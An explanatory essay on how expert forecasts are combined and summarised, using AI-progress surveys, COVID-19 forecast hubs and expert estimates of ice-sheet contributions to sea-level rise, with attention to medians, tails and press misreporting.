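**expected share = p × a + (1 − p) × b**

Respondents who all answer 23% can differ widely on how likely they think rapid progress is. One who expects the panel to be unanimous and correct has a = 1 and b = 0, and so thinks it 23% likely. One who makes titotal's assumptions, a = 49/57 and b = 11/57, must think it only about 6% likely. One who expects just 60% of the panel to recognise rapid progress, and nobody to choose it by mistake, must think it 38% likely.

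The respondents may not have answered the question they were asked. David Mathers, a superforecaster on the panel, admitted in a forum comment that he had given a probability instead of a share. Even Murphy and colleagues described the question in a footnote as asking for the probability that panellists would choose each scenario. titotal concludes that many respondents probably made the same mistake. Nobody can therefore be sure what the average means, even though the report gives it a narrow 95% confidence interval of 22.1% to 23.7%.

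The word "chance" was also a problem for another reason. Respondents had to choose the best match from three scenarios, so the "slow" scenario also had to cover any future with less progress than it describes. Even that scenario has AI doing about half of freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours. Bouchard thought this was far too much progress for the lowest option, and worried that it would raise people's answers. One of the report's authors replied that some panellists thought the slow scenario had already happened.

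The Institute defended the question on three grounds:

- It wanted questions that it could score, so that it could learn which forecasters were accurate.
- It trusts the panel as a whole more than any individual. Ezra Karger gave the example of a stubborn panellist, Bob, who will say "rapid" whatever happens. It is still useful to ask Bob what his colleagues will say.
- The report had five main findings, each with several pieces of evidence, and this question made little difference to any of them.

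The first defence justifies asking the question but not calling the answer a probability. titotal objected to the second that one question can't separate Bob's view of AI from his view of his colleagues. Someone who gives rapid progress a 50% chance and expects the panel to be unanimous will answer 50%, and so will someone who thinks the panel will vote at random. The third is largely fair, since the experts' forecasts for white-collar jobs and mathematics also implied slower progress than the company leaders predicted. But this question was closest to what most readers want to know, and the Institute had quoted the result prominently.

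By 2 December 2025 the Institute had corrected the text, which now states that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will say AI best matches the rapid scenario. The new sentence describes the question accurately, but it can't correct the answers of people who misread the question. titotal suggested asking directly for the chance of rapid progress, and separately for the panel's most common choice and the share who would choose "rapid" if progress really was rapid. The Institute could score the answers about the panel, and readers would have the probability they wanted.

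A summary can also report a median correctly but omit its context. In February 2026 the Institute wrote in a blog post that superforecasters were the "most bullish" group about automated forecasting, because their median date for AI to beat their own benchmark score was 2028, compared with 2030 for experts. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) points out that the blog post left out a warning from the full report that many respondents thought the milestone would mean little, partly because the benchmark compares new AI systems with a fixed human score from 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the matter, but the full report does contain the warning.

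### A median of 2050, if it happens at all

In spring 2026 the Institute asked the panel about AGI, which it defined as a commercial AI system that outperforms highly skilled professionals at nearly all the non-physical tasks in their jobs, at no more than five times the cost. Panellists gave the probability that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI existed. The Institute avoided its earlier mistake by asking for a real probability, though one about the panel's verdict. Panellists then gave dates, assuming that most of the panel would agree by then.

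The median expert gave an 80% chance before 2100. If it happened, the median expert put the chance at 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The Institute's heading combined the two answers as "Most experts expect “AGI” before 2100, with a median forecast" of 2050. Many readers will take this to mean that experts see an even chance of AGI by 2050. To get the overall chance, one has to multiply by the 80%:

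| By | If AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| end of 2099 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.5 ÷ 0.8). That is halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065, so a straight line between them gives 2057 or 2058. If the curve flattens as it rises, as the published points suggest, the date is slightly earlier. The median expert's forecast therefore reaches even odds in the late 2050s, about seven years after the date in the heading.

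This is only approximate, because the median of a set of products is not always the product of the medians. Suppose three experts put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 90%, 80% and 50%, and the chance that it comes by 2050, if it comes before 2100, at 50%, 30% and 90%. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the experts' overall chances of AGI by 2050 are 45%, 24% and 45%, with a median of 45%. Multiplying the medians is exact if the experts rank in the same order on both answers, because the same person is then in the middle each time. People who think AGI is likely probably also expect it sooner, so the error may be small. The Institute could get the exact figure by multiplying each panellist's two answers before taking the median.

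The conditional question also lets sceptics pull the published date earlier. A panellist who puts the chance of AGI this century at 10%, but thinks it will come soon if it comes at all, might answer 2035, even though they think AGI probably won't arrive before 2100.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050, and a 50% chance that, if such an event happened at all, it would happen by 2035. The overall chance by 2035 is therefore about 31%, though it could easily be misquoted as 50%.

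The range from 2039 to 2065 describes how unsure a typical expert is, because the Institute's convention is to publish the medians of the experts' own 25th and 75th percentiles. It doesn't show how far the experts' dates differ from one another, which accounted for about half of the variance in the panel's earlier forecasts. A reader who wants to know how early or late the whole panel thinks AGI might come needs the pooled distribution, including the fifth of the probability assigned to AGI arriving after 2099 or never.

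## COVID-19 forecast hubs and how to combine forecasts that disagree

Epidemic forecasters learn within weeks how accurate they were, while a forecast of AGI by 2050 may take decades to check. Statisticians can therefore score different ways of combining epidemic forecasts, and the COVID-19 pandemic gave them more to score than any earlier epidemic.

In April 2020 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst started the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected forecasts of American cases, hospital admissions and deaths in a single format. By May 2022 it held 92 million predictions from more than 90 teams, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*. The teams came from universities, companies and government, and a few had only one member. Some simulated how infection passes between people, while others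 extrapolated from recent trends.

Teams forecasting deaths gave 23 percentiles, from the 1st to the 99th, for each state and each of the next four weeks, while teams forecasting cases gave seven. Every week the hub combined the forecasts one percentile at a time, a method called quantile averaging, so the combined 95th percentile came only from the teams' 95th percentiles. CDC used the result in its official forecasts.

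### Why the hub replaced the mean with the median

The COVID-19 Forecast Hub at first took the mean of the teams' values at each percentile, then switched to the median in late July 2020. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) dates the first median forecast to the week ending 25 July, while the hub's own timeline gives the week of 28 July.

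Ray, Brooks and colleagues (2022) explain the reason in *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths*. Teams occasionally submitted wild forecasts because of software errors, mistaken assumptions or oddities in the data. A single wild forecast can move the mean a long way but barely affects the median.

For example, Ohio reported a large spike in deaths in February 2021, after the switch to the median. The data's compilers spread those deaths over earlier weeks a few days later, but by then the teams had submitted forecasts that differed by several orders of magnitude. Ray and colleagues were still calculating the mean for comparison, and it did very badly that week. In most weeks the mean and the median scored about the same. In a sister project covering Europe, though, the mean's average error score for deaths, roughly the size of the miss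 in deaths per week, was about 666 higher than the median's.

The median also has drawbacks. It tended to give lower forecasts than the mean, and the combined forecasts of cases were already too low. A single outlying forecast also has almost no influence on it. When the Delta variant began to spread in July 2021, only one model in the hub, Karlen-pypm, predicted rapid growth in cases. A few weeks later, as the wave faded, the same model predicted continued growth and scored worst.

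A hub can give more weight to teams with good recent records. When Ray and colleagues tried this for cases, the weight on Karlen-pypm rose just as its forecasts became inaccurate. From May 2021, the weighted combinations' average scores for cases were over 2,000 worse than the plain median's. Weighting worked better for deaths, because a few teams performed well for months, and the hub adopted a weighted median for deaths in November 2021.

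### How the combined forecast scored

The simplest check on a set of percentiles is coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside an interval. Half of the outcomes should fall inside the 50% interval, which runs from the 25th to the 75th percentile. The 95% interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th.

A team could reach 95% coverage by making its intervals absurdly wide, so the hub's researchers also used a score that penalises width. For an interval that should miss a share α of outcomes:

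**interval score = width + (2/α) × distance by which the outcome falls outside**

Cramer and colleagues give the example of a 50% interval from 40 to 60 and an outcome of 30. The score is the interval's width, 20, plus a penalty because the outcome fell outside it. The penalty is the distance outside, 10, multiplied by 2/0.5 = 4, so the score is 20 + 40 = 60. If the same range were a 95% interval, the multiplier would be 2/0.05 = 40 and the score would be 420. The weighted interval score averages such scores over all of a team's intervals, together with the error of its median. Lower scores are better, and a team gets its best expected score by reporting what it believes.

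Cramer and colleagues scored 28 models' forecasts of deaths in the 50 states, one to four weeks ahead, from April 2020 to October 2021. They divided each score by that of a simple baseline, which assumes that next week's number will equal this week's and sets its intervals from the size of past changes. These are the combined forecast, the baseline and three of the teams' models:

| Forecast | Score relative to baseline | Inside 50% interval | Inside 95% interval |
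|---|---|---|---|
| Combined forecast | 0.61 | 53% | 90% |
| UMass-MechBayes (best single model) | 0.63 | 56% | 93% |
| Baseline | 1.00 | 51% | 88% |
| UCLA-SuEIR (lowest coverage) | 1.37 | 9% | 31% |
| epiforecasts-ensemble1 (worst score) | 3.17 | 46% | 87% |

The combined forecast narrowly had the best score, and 17 of the other 26 models beat the baseline. The intervals of the model in the last row contained nearly as many outcomes as the baseline's, but its score was three times as bad, probably because a few of its misses were very large. Coverage alone is therefore not enough to judge a model.

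Cramer and colleagues also report that the combined forecast ranked in the top half of models more than 75% of the time, although it was the single best forecast less often than any other model. A median always does at least as well as about half of the answers, so a combination built from medians will usually rank in the top half. The average score is stronger evidence, because a median is not mathematically guaranteed to beat the best team over 18 months.

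### What happened when the trend turned

Forecasts have performed much worse when an epidemic is about to change direction, which is when they matter most. Cramer and colleagues found that models generally forecast too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while they were falling. During waves in North Dakota and Florida, the combined forecast's 95% intervals contained fewer than 80% of the outcomes. In Louisiana and Michigan they contained 95% or more, but only because they were very wide.

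Cases were harder to forecast than deaths. Deaths follow reported cases by some weeks, so a team forecasting deaths can look at recent cases, but no comparable early signal exists for cases. Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, evaluated 9.7 million case forecasts. The 95% intervals contained the actual count less than 50% of the time in the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves. Only seven of 22 models beat the baseline, a flat line, at state level. The baseline beat most teams when cases were rising or falling because its intervals were wider. The teams forecast increases most often at the peak, just before cases began to fall.

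An average over the whole period doesn't show how concentrated these failures were. Reich, Tibshirani and colleagues (2021), who led the hub and its partner centre, reported that the combined 95% intervals contained 89% to 92% of outcomes one week ahead. Four weeks ahead, the intervals contained 88% of outcomes for deaths and under 80% for cases. The case intervals worked well for months and then missed the outcomes in most states for several weeks in a row, rather than being slightly too narrow throughout. Case counts tend to rise and fall together across states, so a model that misses a turn in one state misses it in many.

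In September 2021 the hub stopped issuing official case forecasts for more than one week ahead and hospital forecasts for more than 14 days ahead. Reich and colleagues had not fixed a criterion in advance. After looking at the results, they settled on an informal rule that a publishable forecast's 95% intervals should never contain fewer than half of the outcomes in more than three consecutive weeks.

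The combination method partly caused the narrow intervals. Ray and colleagues explain that pooling the forecasts would have widened the intervals whenever the teams disagreed. They did not test pooling because extreme forecasts would have distorted the result, and they had no safe way to screen them out. In July 2021, a screening rule might have removed the one model that was right.

### A hub that pooled probabilities

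The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, which involved many of the same teams, projected cases, hospital admissions and deaths about six months ahead under fixed assumptions, such as whether children aged 5 to 11 would be vaccinated. The projections depended heavily on how each team thought immunity, behaviour and new variants worked, so the hub wanted to keep the differences between teams in the combined result.

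It did so with a trimmed form of pooling, which *Impact of SARS-CoV-2 vaccination of children ages 5–11 years* describes for a round with nine teams. For each possible number of cases, the organisers took each team's probability that the total would be no higher, dropped the highest and lowest probabilities, and averaged the other seven.

Suppose nine teams give these chances that admissions will exceed a hospital's capacity: 0, 0, 5, 5, 10, 60, 80, 90 and 95%. Three ways of combining them give very different warnings:

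| Method | Combined chance |
|---|---|
| Mean of all nine (pooling) | 38% |
| Mean without the highest and lowest | 36% |
| Median | 10% |

Four of the nine teams think the hospital will probably run out of beds, but a reader who sees only the median won't know this. The median is the extreme case of trimming, since it drops every answer except the middle one. With the median, it also hardly matters whether you combine probabilities or quantiles. *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* shows that the two medians are equivalent under certain conditions, for the same reason as in Adamczewski's reanalysis of the AI survey.

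In *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023) found that the pooled projection was consistently more reliable than any single model while the scenarios' assumptions held. Those assumptions held for an average of 22 weeks before an unexpected variant invalidated them. In the round with nine teams, Omicron became dominant in mid-December 2021, about halfway through the 26-week projection period. Pooling can keep every possibility that at least one team included, but it can't add others.

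In these evaluations, each method worked well for its own task, but both failed when hardly any team had foreseen the epidemic's course. The evaluations don't settle which method is better, because the two hubs forecast different things over different periods.

Medians alone can also hide the risk that a hospital will run out of beds. In *Multiple models for outbreak decision support in the face of uncertainty*, several teams projected how different rules for reopening workplaces would affect an American county. The median peak in hospital patients was similar whether workplaces stayed closed or reopened two weeks after the peak in cases. But in a county with 200 hospital beds, for example, the chance of needing more than 200 was 11% if workplaces stayed closed and 34% if they reopened. The differences between the models were at least as large as the uncertainty within any one of them, and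 a single model typically captured less than half of the combined uncertainty.

### When to pool and when to average quantiles

The two invented experts from the start of this subject expect 10 and 30, each with a standard deviation of 2. The table scores both combinations of their forecasts with the continuous ranked probability score, which the weighted interval score approximates. Lower scores are better.

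| Outcome | Quantile averaging | Pooling |
|---|---|---|
| 20, halfway between the experts | 0.5 | 4.4 |
| 10, exactly what one expert expected | 8.9 | 5.2 |

Quantile averaging performs much better than pooling if the experts' errors cancel out, so that the truth lies halfway between their forecasts. Pooling performs better if one expert is right and the other is wrong. If these are the only two possibilities, quantile averaging is the better choice only when the first is at least about 48% likely. That probability depends on why the experts disagree, and it can't be calculated from their distributions.

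Howerton and colleagues scored pooling and quantile averaging on their simulated epidemics, using 1,000 outcomes from each of ten possible futures. The models disagreed about whether immunity wears off, which strongly affects the total number of cases in a year. Pooling scored better on that total for 84% of outcomes. The peak number of cases comes in the first wave, before immunity can wear off, so the models' forecasts of the peak differed only because they assumed different speeds of spread. Quantile averaging scored better on the peak for 54% of outcomes, and for 71% when the true speed was the average of the speeds the models assumed.

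The evidence from real forecasts is mixed. *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* found that averaging quantiles did better than averaging probabilities, or pooling, on American economists' forecasts of growth and inflation, both when the pooled forecast was too narrow and when it was too wide. Theory partly explains this. Pooling well-calibrated forecasts that differ produces a distribution that is too wide, because it adds the forecasters' disagreement to uncertainty that each has already allowed for.

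Cooke found the opposite problem in 49 panels of experts on other subjects. Tests at the 5% level rejected quantile averages as inaccurate in 28 panels but rejected a performance-weighted combination in only three, about as many as chance would produce if it were always accurate. The performance-weighted method pools the experts' probabilities and gives more weight to those who do well on test questions, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of pooling from the benefit of the weights. Still, individual experts are often overconfident, and quantile averaging doesn't widen their ranges.

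This evidence is consistent with the rule that Howerton and colleagues drew from theory, which is to average quantiles when forecasters differ because of independent noise and to pool their distributions when they hold rival views of how the world works. Taking the median also protects against gross errors when the differences are noise. If forecasters hold rival views, the organisers can report those views separately instead of pooling them.

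Neither method corrects a mistake that teams share because their forecasts are not independent, as when they use the same faulty data or all extrapolate the same trend. The case forecasts before each wave had this problem.

On many panels, forecasters disagree both because of noise and because they hold rival views. Howerton and colleagues suggest that forecasts may fall into groups with similar assumptions, and that different methods may suit differences within and between groups. An organiser could average quantiles within each group and then pool the groups. This requires knowing what each forecaster assumed, and a form that asks only for numbers won't collect that. If the assumptions are unknown, the organiser can combine all the forecasts by each method and check whether the choice changes any decision. If it does, decision-makers need to see both results.

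### What the public saw, and what CDC stopped publishing

In January 2021, CDC's *COVID-19 Forecasts* (2021) opened with the number of forecasting groups, 33, and a range rather than a median. The combined forecast was that 1.3 to 2.4 million new cases "will likely be reported" in the week ending 6 February. The page sorted the groups by their assumptions about social distancing. Four assumed it would change, 28 assumed it would stay the same, and one combined both. The page also had charts of the forecasts and data to download.

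This was a much better summary than a single number, but it gave no probability for "likely", and the range was the combined forecast's own interval, which didn't allow for the spread between teams. Lopez and colleagues found that national forecasts made in January 2021 missed a large fall in cases, and that only the one-week-ahead intervals contained the reported numbers.

CDC had already warned readers about such misses in November 2020. Its *COVID-19 Forecasts* (2020) gave a range of 1.1 to 2.5 million reported cases and said that more outcomes than expected had recently fallen outside the intervals, and that the intervals might not reflect "the full range of future reported case numbers".

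At least one news outlet passed on both the range and the caveat. Becker's Hospital Review's *3 COVID-19 forecasts to know this week* reported that between 900 and 11,600 people would probably be admitted to hospital on 11 March 2022, and repeated CDC's warning not to rely on the forecasts for the timing of rapid changes. Admissions were "projected to fall", but the daily average had been 8,642 in mid-February, so the range included a rise of about a third. One article is weak evidence, but its writer had no median to put in the headline and reported the range.

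CDC stopped publishing case forecasts in December 2021, according to Lopez and colleagues, or in February 2022, according to CDC's *COVID-19 Forecasting and Mathematical Modeling*. Lopez and colleagues attribute the decision to repeated periods of low coverage during surges. In most places, reported cases had fallen outside the 95% intervals of the last set of forecasts at every horizon. In a January 2022 notice, *COVID-19 Forecasts*, the US health department (HHS) gave "low reliability" as the reason and said the forecasts would not return until their performance had improved for a sustained period. Forecasts of deaths ended in March 2023, and forecasts of hospital admissions paused in May 2024.

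CDC now runs the hub itself and again publishes forecasts of hospital admissions, still using the median of the teams' percentiles. CDC's *Behind the Model* shows a typical chart, with a grey line for each team, a blue line for the combined forecast and a blue band for its 95% interval. The band doesn't widen when the grey lines move apart, so readers have to look at the grey lines to see how far the teams disagree.

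## Expert estimates of ice-sheet melting, where the upper tail matters most

The ice sheets of Greenland and Antarctica would raise the sea by about 65 metres if they melted completely. How much they will add by 2100 is the largest uncertainty in sea-level forecasts. Scientists have measured the ice sheets' net gains and losses only since 1992, and computer models can't yet reliably predict whether parts of Antarctica will become unstable. Glaciologists also can't check their forecasts within weeks, as the epidemic teams could. Jonathan Bamber, a glaciologist at the University of Bristol, has therefore led two studies in which specialists gave their own probabilities. His team tested the specialists on questions with known answers and gave more weight to those who did well.

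Anyone deciding the height of a sea wall needs the upper end of an ice-sheet forecast more than its median. Newspapers reported the upper end, as "two metres", but most left out its probability.

### Whom the researchers asked

For *An expert judgement assessment of future sea level rise* (2013), Bamber and Aspinall invited 26 experts in 2010 to estimate how fast each ice sheet would be raising the sea in 2100. Fourteen replied, and 13 of them answered the same questions again in 2012. Each gave a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile. The pooled median was 5.4 mm a year, with a 5% chance of 17.6 mm or more. Bamber and Aspinall assumed that the rate would climb in a straight line from the recent 0.9 mm a year, which gave a median total of 29 cm by 2100 and a 90% range of 10 to 84 cm.

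The experts' median estimate for West Antarctica hardly changed between the two rounds, but their upper limit rose from 10.5 to 16.9 mm a year. Anyone who compared only the medians would have missed the growing concern that this ice sheet could become unstable within the century.

For the second study, *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (2019), Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues brought together 22 experts at two-day workshops in early 2018, 13 in Washington and nine near London. This time the team fixed the warming at either 2°C or 5°C above pre-industrial temperatures by 2100. For Greenland, West Antarctica and East Antarctica, the experts estimated how much snow would accumulate, how much meltwater would run off and how much ice would flow into the sea. They discussed the questions together but answered privately. Few changed their answers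 after seeing provisional results.

The experts also estimated how likely extremes are to occur together. The team asked them how likely runoff would be to exceed its 95th percentile if ice flow from Greenland exceeded its own. For unrelated processes, the answer would be 5%. These estimates are needed because percentiles can't just be added. For 2300 with 5°C of warming, the three ice sheets' 95th percentiles sum to 1,208 cm, but the 95th percentile of their total is 966 cm, since all three are unlikely to reach their extremes at once. If the ice sheets were independent, the 95th percentile of the total would be 823 cm. *Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks* uses the same judgments to show how ignoring such links can lead analysts to underestimate extreme outcomes.

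### How test questions set the weights

The mathematician Roger Cooke, a co-author of the 2019 study, developed the weighting method. He also wrote the criticism of quantile averaging described earlier. Each expert gave the same three percentiles for 16 quantities whose true values the team could look up. A typical question from the earlier study asked for the net gain or loss of ice on Iceland's main glaciers in 2009–10.

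An expert with accurate percentiles should find about 5% of the true values below the 5th percentile, 45% between the 5th and the median, 45% between the median and the 95th, and 5% above. Cooke's accuracy score is the probability that such an expert would, by bad luck, stray at least as far from these shares as the real expert did:

**accuracy = P(χ²₃ > 2N Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ))**

Here N is the number of questions, sᵢ are the observed shares, pᵢ are the expected ones, and χ²₃ is a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom. Three invented experts with 16 questions each would score as follows:

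| Below 5th | 5th to median | Median to 95th | Above 95th | Accuracy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 7 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0.001 |

The last expert's ranges are far too narrow, since half the true values fall outside ranges that should contain 90% of them.

An expert could score well on accuracy just by giving wide ranges, so Cooke multiplies the accuracy score by a second score, for informativeness, which rewards narrow ranges. The product sets the expert's weight, but anyone whose accuracy falls below a cut-off gets no weight. In the 2019 study, accuracy scores varied by seven orders of magnitude and informativeness scores by a factor of three, so the weights depended almost entirely on accuracy.

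Eight of the 22 experts passed the cut-off of 0.01, six from the Washington workshop and two from the London one. The team then pooled their distributions with these weights. In its instructions, the team tells other researchers, in capitals, not to average the quantiles.

### What the experts forecast

To get the total rise in sea level, Bamber and colleagues added projections from earlier studies for the expansion of warming water, for mountain glaciers and for water stored on land. All figures are centimetres above the level in 2000, for the year 2100:

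| | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2°C, ice sheets only | 3 | 26 | 81 |
| 2°C, total rise | 36 | 69 | 126 |
| 5°C, ice sheets only | 7 | 51 | 178 |
| 5°C, total rise | 62 | 111 | 238 |

The distributions are skewed upwards. With 5°C of warming, the 95th percentile for the ice sheets is 127 cm above the median, while the 5th is only 44 cm below it. The skew increases with time. By 2200 the median is 130 cm, the 83rd percentile is 251 cm and the 95th is 750 cm.

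The experts disagreed about why West Antarctica is losing ice. Seven thought natural variation largely caused the recent losses, seven put more weight on outside causes such as a warming climate, and eight gave the two equal weight. For Greenland, 18 of the 22 attributed the losses largely or entirely to outside causes.

The forecast for 2100 had also become less certain since the 2012 round, although glaciologists had learned a good deal in between. Bamber and colleagues note that this is not unusual, because people may widen their ranges as they come to understand how complicated a problem is.

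### How much the tail depends on a few people

Critics of such studies ask why some experts should count more than others. The choice can make a large difference. Before the 2018 workshops, the team tried both ways of combining nine experts' answers for 3°C of warming. Equal weights gave a median of 58 cm and a 95th percentile of 112 cm. Cooke's weights, which counted only two of the nine, gave 31 cm and 72 cm.

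Two critics of the 2013 study, Hylke de Vries and Roderik van de Wal, proposed a "consensus distribution". Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke (2016) replied in *A commentary on "how to interpret expert judgment assessments"*, showing that this amounts to averaging quantiles. With two experts, the combined density at each percentile is the harmonic mean of their densities there. If one expert's density is 0.99 and the other's is 0.01, the combined density is about 0.02, so an expert who thinks an outcome nearly impossible can almost rule it out for both. Quantile averages also did badly in Cooke's tests of past panels, described earlier. Independent researchers studied 62 panels, using some of the test questions to set the experts' weights and the rest to score the combinations. The weighted combinations generally beat the equally weighted ones.

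This is good evidence that weighting improves answers to test questions, but weaker evidence that it improves forecasts for 2100, because test questions concern measurements that already exist. Nobody yet knows whether a specialist who is well calibrated about Icelandic glaciers is also better at judging whether West Antarctica will collapse.

The small number of experts is a bigger worry, especially for the tails. Cooke's procedure can also search for the cut-off that gives the best combined score. In 2019 that cut-off was 0.399, the score of the middle expert in the invented example, and it would have left only two of the 22 experts with any weight. Bamber and colleagues chose 0.01 so that both workshops would be represented, which gave a combined score nearly as good and somewhat wider ranges. But an expert who barely passes the 0.01 cut-off gets about a fortieth of the weight of an equally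 informative expert who scores 0.4, so two people may still have had much of the influence.

The team replies that it removed experts one at a time and found the scores very robust. But those scores measure the combined forecast's accuracy and informativeness, and they could stay the same while the 95th percentile for sea level moved. A single expert can matter a lot. One heavily weighted expert had counted all the ice flowing into the sea, including ice that already displaces water and so doesn't raise its level. The team had to use a model to correct the answers for both Antarctic ice sheets.

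The experts also did not say how the remaining 5% of probability was spread above their 95th percentiles. The software spreads it evenly up to a limit slightly above the highest answer anyone gave. The 2013 study used a different smooth curve, and de Vries and van de Wal warned that its high-end results depended on such choices. *Probabilistic inversion of expert assessments to inform projections* also reports that three ways of turning expert assessments into curves gave considerably different projections for Antarctica, particularly in the tails. The median is much less affected by all these problems, but it is also much less useful for building sea walls.

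### "Two metres" without its probability

The press release for the second study, the University of Bristol's *Expert judgement provides better understanding of the effect of melting ice sheets* (2019), mentions a "small but meaningful probability" of a rise above two metres in the warmer scenario, but gives neither a percentage nor a median. GlobalMass, Bamber's research project, listed five of the resulting headlines. Three named two metres or six feet, and none gave a probability.

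In *Global sea levels may rise more than two metres by 2100*, published in The Independent, Weston (2019) never gave the probability of that rise and attributed the study to "a United Nations body". Weston also wrote that 2°C of warming would cause a 26 cm rise, but that is the median for the ice sheets alone, and the total was 69 cm. A reader would have expected too much sea-level rise in the warmer scenario and too little in the cooler one.

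The BBC's *Climate change* did better. It gave the range of 62 to 238 cm, explained that this ran from the 5th to the 95th percentile, and quoted a scientist who called the high values unlikely. But its third sentence says that the real level "may be around double" the old maximum of just under a metre, while the experts' median was 111 cm. The article says only near the end that the chance of such a rise is about 5%. The old "maximum" was also only the top of a range that climate scientists had called likely. An AFP story, *2-metre sea level rise 'plausible' by 2100* (2019), makes a similar mistake in describing the new range as "topping out at 238 cm". The experts' pooled forecast gave a 5% chance of more than that, and a 1% chance of more than 329 cm.

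Even reports that included a probability disagreed about it. PolicyBristol's *Sea level rise could displace millions of people within two generations*, from the researchers' own university, gives a 5% chance of more than two metres. An undated slide from the University of Hawaii gives 10% for 6.5 feet, almost the same height. The published percentiles are closer to the slide's figure. In the warmer scenario the 83rd percentile is 174 cm and the 95th is 238 cm, so the chance of exceeding 200 cm must lie between 5% and 17%, and interpolating gives 10% to 12%. The 5% chance is for exceeding 238 cm, but the abstract's statement that the total "exceeds 2 m at the 95th percentile" makes the two heights easy to confuse.

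All these probabilities also assume 5°C of warming. At 2°C, the 99th percentile is only 163 cm. *Public understanding of climate change-related sea-level rise*, a study of New Zealanders' beliefs, describes a two-metre rise as possible "under a low-probability, high-emissions scenario", which applies "low-probability" to the emissions scenario instead of the rise.

This wording could have avoided nearly all of these errors: "If the world warms by 5°C by 2100, experts' pooled forecast is that sea level will rise about 1.1 metres, with roughly a one in ten chance of more than two metres. If it warms by 2°C, the forecast is about 0.7 metres, with less than a 1% chance of more than two metres."

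### How the IPCC showed the tail in 2021

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science, had to decide whether to include these judgments in its 2021 report. In the report's *Summary for Policymakers*, Allan, Arias and colleagues give a likely sea-level rise of 63 to 101 cm by 2100 under very high emissions. They have low confidence in a rise "approaching 2 m by 2100" but cannot rule it out, because scientists understand ice-sheet processes so poorly.

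The full chapter, which the panel released with the IPCC's *List of corrigenda to be implemented* (2021), sets three projections for very high emissions side by side. They are in centimetres above the average for 1995–2014:

| Treatment of the ice sheets | Median | 17th to 83rd percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Processes with at least medium confidence | 77 | 63 to 101 |
| A model in which tall ice cliffs collapse | 99 | 82 to 119 |
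| The 2019 expert judgments | 101 | 70 to 161 |

The IPCC used only the first row as its official likely range, which it defines as having a probability of at least 66%. It gave no 90% range, because processes in which it had low confidence could add substantially to the total. One of the chapter's charts shows the other two projections in lighter shading.

A co-author of another expert survey, writing on RealClimate (2021), welcomed the use of expert judgment and noted that the extra uncertainty is all on the high side. It is better to keep the rows separate, since they rest on conflicting accounts of how ice behaves. But a planner who reads only that two metres "cannot be ruled out" doesn't learn whether the chance is 1% or 10%. The dashed line for the high-end case in the summary's chart marks the 83rd percentile, so 17% of the probability in those projections lies above it, but a reader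 could easily take the line for the worst outcome.

Horton and Grandey later estimated a 90% range for sea-level rise by the end of the century under high emissions. The top of that range, the 95th percentile, is 1.9 metres. They recommend using such a figure for long-lasting critical infrastructure.

*Scalable Delphi* (2026) reports a different kind of update, in which a panel of five experts simulated by the language model GPT-5.1 answered the 2019 questions. When the researchers added measurements made since 2018, the panel's medians fell by about 20%. The researchers don't claim that the size of this change is right. The measurements covered at most six years and showed ice losses close to their 2000–2010 rate, so they provide little evidence about a collapse late in the century.

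### Choosing a percentile by the cost of being wrong

A planner who must choose one number can work out which percentile to use. Suppose each centimetre of protection too few costs U, and each centimetre too many costs O. Building one centimetre higher saves U if the sea rises above the wall and wastes O if it doesn't. If F is the probability that the sea stays at or below the current height, the extra centimetre is worth building as long as U × (1 − F) is greater than O × F. The two are equal when

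**F = U / (U + O)**

so the best height is that percentile of the forecast. When U and O are equal, it is the 50th percentile, so the median is the best number only for someone who loses as much by guessing too low as by guessing too high. When U is nine times O, it is the 90th.

Take a planner who expects 5°C of warming and has to decide how much of a wall's height to allow for the ice sheets. Each centimetre too few will cost $9 million in flood damage, and each centimetre too many will cost $1 million in unnecessary construction. The 2019 study's median for the ice sheets is 51 cm and its 90th percentile is 141 cm. Bamber and colleagues also report the average outcome overall (67 cm), above the median (106 cm) and above the 90th percentile (194 cm), which is enough to calculate the expected losses:

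| Allowance | Average shortfall | Average excess | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 cm (median) | 27.5 cm | 11.5 cm | $259 million |
| 141 cm (90th percentile) | 5.3 cm | 79.3 cm | $127 million |

If a planner allows for the median rise of 51 cm, there is a 50% chance that the sea will rise further, in which case the average rise is 106 cm. The average shortfall is therefore half of the 55 cm difference, or 27.5 cm. Allowing for the median instead of the 90th percentile would double the planner's expected loss, even though the 90th percentile will probably turn out to be far too high.

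The answer changes if the planner is unsure about the warming. If 2°C and 5°C are equally likely, the chance of the ice sheets adding more than 112 cm is half of the 17% chance at 5°C plus half of the chance at 2°C, which is at most 5%. The total is between 8.5% and 11%, so the 90th percentile of the combined forecast is about 112 cm, compared with 141 cm at 5°C. A planner who treated 5°C as certain would build nearly 30 cm too high.

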